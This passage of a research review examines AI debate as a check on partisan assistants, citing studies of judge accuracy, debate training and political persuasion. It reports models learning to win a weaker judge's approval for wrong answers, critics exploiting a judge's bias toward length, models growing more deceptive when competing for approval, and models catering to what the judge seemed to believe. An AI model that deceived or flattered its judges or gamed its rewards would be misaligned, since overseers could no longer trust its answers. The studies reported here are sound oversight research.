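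Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51 percent before and 49 after. Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points. The final 58 percent matches 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing.

A second group of people also read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent before they discussed it with others. The two groups together were right about 61 percent of the time, clearly better than guessing. So the newer study supports the finding that two opposed models help people more than one does, though the effect is modest. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

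Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related claims. After a debate on one claim, people answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58 percent of the time, which again could be luck. If corrections do not spread, a user would need a separate debate for nearly every false claim that follows from a mistaken view.

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges to reduce the influence of any one person's beliefs. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' answers in this way, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. Counting confident judges more heavily gave 65 percent. Letting the judges talk it over did not improve accuracy further.

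### When the judge is another model

A user with two conflicting answers might ask a third assistant to decide between them. Carro and colleagues found that models are unreliable at this. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be due to chance.

They also instructed some judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 91 percent of claims correctly when given a true belief and 13 percent when given a false one. Afterwards, the figures were 93 and 8 percent, so the debates slightly widened the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4 to 20 percent with a false belief, but it still usually sided with the belief it was given. A partisan assistant is therefore a poor choice of judge, even when both sides have argued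 well.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the participants. The instructions in that study may have overridden less of what the models knew.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when an opponent will help the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

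The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two failures, the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of checking it. One criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. If human judges behave similarly, a user could get most of the benefit of debate by asking a second assistant for its best objection and then looking up the evidence. This is a reasonable guess rather than an established rule, because the evidence comes from only five combinations, all tested on code and puzzles.

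Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and the first good evidence on whether this works is recent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. When trained alone, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. When a second player criticized each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead gave 77.3 percent.

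But with no limit on length, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but excluded some more detailed objections. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models that competed for an audience's approval became more deceptive. An opponent that can reply may reduce that danger, but someone has to set and enforce the rules of the contest, and nobody does this for companies that sell rival assistants.

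### Models assigned to a party

Assigning a model a party allegiance constrains it less than assigning it a single answer to defend, and models do not always stay in the role. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) had language models play people with different political views in a debate. The models tended to drift toward their own built-in leaning, even when it conflicted with the role. After the researchers retrained a model to change that leaning, its characters drifted toward the new one.

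Models may also argue less persuasively for a side they do not favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first identified which side each model preferred on subjective questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended that side, although their arguments for the other side scored higher for quality in direct comparisons. If two partisan assistants ran on the same left-leaning model, the conservative one could be at a disadvantage even if neither got a fact wrong.

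When free to choose a side, the models in that study tended to defend what the judge seemed to believe rather than the position they preferred. This is a serious problem for debate as a check on partisan assistants, because two models that both cater to the same user may end up arguing the same side.

He and colleagues built a left bot and a right bot, and both gave the correct verdict on most headlines, including those that hurt their side. This suggests that a model can represent a side without denying facts. A debater with an assigned answer cannot concede in this way. A developer who tells an assistant to speak like a conservative may therefore get the usual verdicts in conservative language. But telling it to win every argument for the Republicans means asking for false claims whenever the facts favour the Democrats.

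### How accurate one-sided persuasion is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 of the models' claims. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, and a model that has to produce many of these quickly may run out of true ones.

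The side a model argues for also affects its accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had models campaign for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right. The models could have learned this from inaccurate campaign text, or the standard used to judge accuracy could favour the left. The right-leaning bot built by He and colleagues was also slightly less accurate than the left-leaning one, although both used the same model.

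Inaccurate claims do not always leave people misinformed. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues had people in Britain research climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Those who used a chatbot and those who searched the web both came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already thought. Neither instruction detectably changed which true and false statements people believed.

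Conspiracy theories seem to be different. He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others, which found that language models were as good at raising belief in conspiracies as at lowering it. One possible reason is that a model instructed to argue for or against higher immigration can do so by selecting true facts, as the third position on partisan assistants predicts, but a model instructed to argue for a false conspiracy theory can hardly do so without saying something false.

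If a model arguing alone can persuade a judge of a falsehood as easily as the truth, any advantage for the truth must come from the opponent. In 2024 debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, this advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled, but Kenton and colleagues found no such clear trend. In consultancy, where a single model advises the judge, Khan and colleagues found that greater skill helped advisers defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one.

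### Most customers hear one side

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a customer who asks one assistant and decides whether to believe it is in the position of the judge in consultancy. But the experiments don't show that customers would always do better with a debate, because in most of them the experimenters make the single adviser wrong half the time, and most assistants are wrong much less often.

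Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. After a single adviser that argued for the right answer, 84 percent of judges answered correctly, while after one that argued for the wrong answer, only 37 percent did. If people responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, their accuracy would depend on how often it was right:

| How often the single adviser is right | Judges' accuracy afterwards |
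|---|---|
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% |

After a debate, judges were right 70 percent of the time, so a single adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have served them better. This comparison probably favors the single adviser, since a real assistant makes its mistakes on hard questions, where people are least able to notice them.

An assistant can also be accurate overall but unreliable on the claims where a user most needs a second opinion. Suppose a partisan assistant is right on 95 percent of ordinary questions but only 40 percent of those where the truth embarrasses its party. Its users would do well to trust it on the ordinary questions. On the embarrassing ones, they would be right about 56 percent of the time, and a debate would help them. But they would have to recognize which kind of question they were asking, which is difficult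 for someone who shares the assistant's politics.

The debates in these experiments also had advantages that the market lacks. Both sides usually had equal skill and space, and each could read and attack the other's arguments. Someone who asks Arya and ChatGPT the same question gets two separate answers, neither of which mentions the other's mistakes. Collina and colleagues' theoretical results also depend on companies responding to what their rivals' models tell users.

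A few trials and products come closer to a debate between opposed models. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, every participant used both the left and the right bot, but for different headlines, so nobody heard both sides of the same claim. When Grok and Perplexity both replied to the same post on X, readers saw two verdicts side by side, but not a debate. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a search tool in which characters played by a language model debated controversial issues. Its users became less attached to their initial beliefs than users of an ordinary search system.

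In that study, as in the others, researchers showed people the debate. Customers would have to seek out the other side themselves, and many see no need. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British voters just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 87 percent considered them accurate and 62 percent politically neutral.
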